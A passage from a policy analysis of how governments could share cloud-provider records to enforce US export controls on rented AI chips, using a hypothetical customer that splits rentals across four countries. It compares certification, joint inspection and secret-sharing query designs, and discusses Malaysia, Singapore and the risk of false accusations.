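### Privacy, commercial secrecy and Chinese law

Privacy laws protect people more than companies. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, a foreign court order generally does not justify sending personal data abroad unless an international agreement supports it. Personal data includes the names and network addresses of Tanglin's engineers, but usually not the number of chips the company rents. The figures BIS needs for the threshold are therefore easier to share than the sign-in records that could link Tanglin to Northlake.

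Commercial secrecy also protects the figures. Cloud contracts commonly forbid the provider to disclose a customer's business unless the law requires it, so Meru could answer a court order but perhaps not an informal request. Malaysian rules do not require data centres to reveal their end users, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. The Malaysian government may therefore have no customer list to share.

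Secrecy can also stop the United States from sharing information with other governments. American law generally keeps export licence applications out of public view unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The News International reports that the list of importers would allow Malaysia to track shipments in a public registry. BIS might find it easier to share the importers' names if Malaysia kept them confidential.

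China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. In serious cases, fines can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the authorities can close the business. The ban covers Northlake's messages and accounts in Hangzhou, which would be the best evidence of why Northlake used Tanglin, but not Meru's logs in Johor. An investigator should therefore look first for copies outside China, as in the Cadence case.

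### One customer and four data centres

Now suppose that Northlake splits its order among four subsidiaries with unrelated names. Each rents 4 million TPP, about 253 H100s, from one of four unconnected data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Northlake gets 16 million TPP, a third more than the threshold of 12 million, but each data centre supplies only a third of the threshold.

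On the most natural reading, this does not breach the remote access rule, which counts separate sites together only if they are "linked". BIS's summary of the rule refers to "data centers" in the plural, but there would be little reason to define linked sites if any group of sites counted.

The answer could change if Northlake connected the four sites. In October 2026, for example, the American company WhiteFibre began offering two linked data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster. They exchange data over 12 strands of private optical fibre, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*. Northlake could link its sites more loosely without the operators' help. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents, using ordinary internet connections. Each group of chips worked alone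 for a while, then exchanged results with the others.

It is unclear whether sites connected only by the customer's software count as "linked". Morrison Foerster's summary of the definition includes "digital links", so BIS could argue that they do. The evidence would come from network traffic. If the model had 100 billion parameters and each site sent an 8-bit copy of its results every hour, that would be 100 gigabytes an hour per site, or 2.4 terabytes a day. The operator in Thailand would see only a regular burst of traffic to an unfamiliar address. An investigator with the records of all four operators could see that the bursts matched.

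Without a witness or Northlake's own files, investigators could discover the arrangement only by pooling records. Each operator knows about its own 4 million TPP, and so does each government if it asks. But none of the operators has "knowledge" that its site is part of something larger, so BIS would struggle to prove a breach even if investigators linked the sites. Pooling the records could make later breaches easier to prove. If an agency warned all four operators about the total and the links between the sites, an operator that then supplied more chips to Northlake could no longer plead ignorance.

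BIS could instead amend the rule to count all the computing power a customer rents worldwide. But an operator could comply only if it could find out how much the customer was renting from other operators.

Nvidia may already have some of the information needed. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some know-your-customer information and to limit their Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. The limit does not enforce the American rule, since 49 per cent of a 2,000-chip data centre is 980 H100s, well above the threshold. But if Nvidia kept the customer information from every partner, it could look for customers in several countries with the same Chinese parent. However, it would have to report its own customers' customers, and it would have no information about rentals of AMD chips.

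### Three designs for shared evidence

Each government could check its own providers and share only its conclusions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system, in which an international body would certify countries instead of companies, and members could refuse to supply chips to a country without a certificate. A United Nations agency audits national aviation regulators in much the same way.

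This is the easiest design for governments to accept, because customer records stay in their home country. It would fail in the Northlake example, because each of the four governments could truthfully certify that its data centre was below the threshold. To avoid this, the governments would have to share at least the name of each large customer's parent company and the amount of computing power the customer rents.

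A joint inspectorate working for the whole group could see the providers' records and add up the four rentals itself. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a related system for verifying agreements on AI training, in which inspectors examine samples of chips and check how their owners used them. Brazil and Argentina have run a joint agency for nuclear material since the early 1990s, with each country's inspectors visiting the other's plants.

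A joint inspectorate would produce the best evidence, because the same people could collect the original logs and explain them in court, but it would also be the most expensive design. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year on safeguards, though that covers more than 180 countries. An inspectorate's database would also be a tempting target for spies, because it would list the customers of every large cloud company in the group.

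Cloud providers could jointly answer a question such as "How much computing power does Northlake rent in total?" without revealing their individual answers. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask et al., 2020) makes the general case for this kind of controlled disclosure. No government is known to have proposed it for cloud records.

One way to do it is for each provider to split its figure into random parts that add up to the true amount. It sends each part to a server that a different government runs. Each server adds up the parts it has received and publishes only its total. In millions of TPP, the Northlake query might look like this:

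| Provider in | Server A | Server B | Server C | True amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 9 | −7 | 2 | 4 |
| Thailand | −3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Indonesia | 6 | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Brazil | 1 | 8 | −5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **13** | **7** | **−4** | **16** |

Server A cannot infer Malaysia's true figure of 4 from the 9 it receives. The three published totals add up to 16, so the group learns that Northlake is above the 12 million threshold but not which providers it uses. A real system would use much larger random numbers and could reveal only whether the total exceeded the threshold. It would also have to limit repeated queries, because somebody who ran the query with and without Brazil could work out Brazil's figure from the difference.

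Adding up the figures is easy, but every provider first has to recognise that its customer belongs to Northlake. The query will miss any customer that has hidden its parent company from its provider. If the Brazilian operator alone mistakes its customer for an independent company, the total falls to exactly 12 million, which does not exceed the threshold.

Banks have experimented with similar methods. In Project Aurora (2023), the Bank for International Settlements tested pooled analysis on artificial data and found that it could detect up to three times as many money-laundering networks as banks working alone. Since April 2024, Singapore has run a simpler system called COSMIC, which lets six large banks exchange information about a customer who shows enough warning signs. Neither system requires a government to see every customer of every bank.

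| Design | What other governments learn | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| National certification | Which providers passed | Audits in each country | Orders split between countries; lenient auditors |
| Joint inspectorate | Customers, ownership and usage | Permanent staff and a sensitive database | Providers that keep false records or stay outside the group |
| Common queries | A total for each parent company | Shared software and company identifiers | Hidden parents; false figures from providers |

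Using common queries and legal requests together would probably work best. The queries could find the few companies whose combined rentals were above the threshold, and governments could then use legal requests to obtain full records for those companies alone. A query result could justify an order to preserve logs within days, but it would not be enough to punish anyone.

### What existing groups exchange

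Several groups of governments already cooperate on export enforcement. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand formed the Export Enforcement Five in 2023, mainly to stop goods reaching Russia. The G7 has a working group on the same subject. In 2024 the United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Disruptive Technology Protection Network, through which their enforcement agencies share information and experience. The older Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, who exchange information about some exports and licence refusals, but Russia is a member and can block decisions because they require consensus.

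The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to protect the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Members sign a non-binding declaration whose aims include keeping sensitive technology away from countries of concern. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Singapore were among the first to join. BIS still named Singapore eleven months later as a country with a higher risk of diversion.

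None of these groups is publicly known to exchange cloud providers' customer or usage records. Their published work concerns goods, shipping routes and suspicious buyers. The agencies may share such records privately in individual cases, but a routine exchange would need the cooperation of many providers and would be hard to keep secret.

The closest model for publishing shared findings may be the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Eleven countries formed it in 2024 after Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Members contribute evidence to joint reports, including one in 2025 on North Korean hackers and remote IT workers. They did not need a new treaty or an inspectorate, but the team cannot compel a company to hand over anything.

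Singapore and the United States are working on a mechanism to help enforce American chip controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). The two governments have not said whether the mechanism will cover cloud records.

### Pressure on the five named countries

The remote access rule gives other countries a reason to cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The department will consider restricting imports from them, requiring new licences for advanced chips and downgrading their status in the American export control system. It may also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips,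 and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries to this list.

BIS's summary does not define tolerance, which could discourage governments from looking for violations. If Malaysia found and reported ten illegal rentals, the US government could treat the report as evidence of either diligence or tolerance, while a government that never looked would have nothing to report. BIS could reduce this problem by promising not to hold promptly reported violations against a government, much as it reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations.

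Malaysia has partly complied. On 10 November, before the rule appeared, Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry said that nobody had cleared the company and that it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. After BIS released the rule, Johari told data centres to comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026) and asked Washington to clarify the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). By 1 December the government had ordered the operators of 117 approved data-centre projects not to do business with the seven companies Washington had blacklisted over Megaspeed.

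However, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim would let the United States restrict where American companies send the chips they make in Malaysia, but would not accept the same restriction on Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position concerns manufacturing rather than rented computing power, so it is unclear whether Malaysia would help enforce the rule against a Chinese cloud customer. On 6 December, Anwar said that negotiations were continuing and that he wanted the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to take a common position, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, have also begun discussing a joint approach.

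Singapore has been more willing to admit American investigators. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Wong offered in November to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use advanced chips. CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026) reports that he also said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore only pass through the country. If so, inspections in Singapore would miss most of them, and investigators would need records from the countries where the chips end up.

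Singapore's authorities said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from American counterparts in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Anwar said the next day that Malaysia had not received a formal request from Singapore or the United States. This is a poor record of cooperation, given that all three governments had an interest in the same company and the case did not require cloud logs. Singapore and the United States have since agreed to keep communications open on the investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

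Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil do not appear to have made a similar offer or order by early December. An ASEAN position could cover Indonesia and Thailand but not Brazil.

### Chips and providers outside the group

A sharing agreement cannot give its members records from a provider in a country that has not joined. If the agreement worked, customers would have a reason to move to providers in such countries. The agreement also does not cover chips that a Chinese company owns and runs itself, since there is no rental to report.

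New data centres still need chips, and the leading chips come from a few companies that the United States and its partners can regulate. BIS requires a licence for the prohibited use in any foreign country, so suppliers could be more cautious about countries that refuse to share records. Their caution would not affect chips already installed there, which may remain useful for years.

The United States has a gap of its own, because the remote access rule appears not to cover chips rented there and American providers have no general duty to identify their foreign customers. If Northlake added an American data centre to its four foreign ones, the other governments could reasonably ask for the American records too. They have little reason to share their own providers' records if the United States does not reciprocate.

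### Fear of commercial use

A competing cloud company would value a list of who rents computing power, where and how much. American companies compete with local ones in all five named countries, and the rule already gives the American companies an advantage by exempting them from the new country-based licence requirement if they file reports. BIS is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports. Brazil has particular reason for caution because in 2013 the broadcaster Globo reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had spied on the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. American officials denied stealing trade secrets to help American companies.

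An agreement on bank data shows how a supplier coalition could limit the risk of sharing cloud records. Since 2010 the EU has let the US Treasury search certain international payment records for evidence of terrorist financing. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each American request for data, and an overseer appointed by the EU can block individual searches. The coalition could apply similar checks to cloud records and ban their use for trade promotion. Common queries would offer stronger protection, because the United States would not receive the customer lists.

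### Unequal capacity and false accusations

Malaysia has records for far less computing capacity than it would need to inspect. Teoh cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Not all of that is for AI, but one megawatt of H100 servers is enough to reach the threshold. Companies can import AI chips without a licence, although since July 2025 they have needed a permit to send American ones out of the country.

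Malaysia can enforce controls on goods when it knows what to look for. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 customs officers seized chips worth about 49.5 million ringgit while pursuing a suspected smuggling ring at the main airport. Finding a hidden cloud customer takes different skills. The supplier states could pay for shared analysts, but the cheapest help would be to give Malaysia the list of importers it has already requested. BIS will soon have some of the names from licence applications.

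Pooled records can also spread one country's mistake to all the others. The News International's report on the blacklisted companies places PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia, but "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. If an analyst copied that entry into a shared database, the next request might go to the wrong government. Similar company names could cause a more serious error if a query added an innocent customer's chips to Northlake's total.

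A suspected violation can do financial damage long before anyone proves it. YTL Power, whose parent group is one of Nvidia's Malaysian cloud partners, lost an eighth of its market value in a week in November as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stopped. One said that "no lender will touch you" once the United States opens an investigation.

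A match should first lead to a confidential request for records, and the company should have a chance to correct its ownership details before any government names it. Officials would need to preserve the logs before contacting the company, in case the match is right. If the match is wrong, the government that supplied the faulty record should have to correct it everywhere it was shared.
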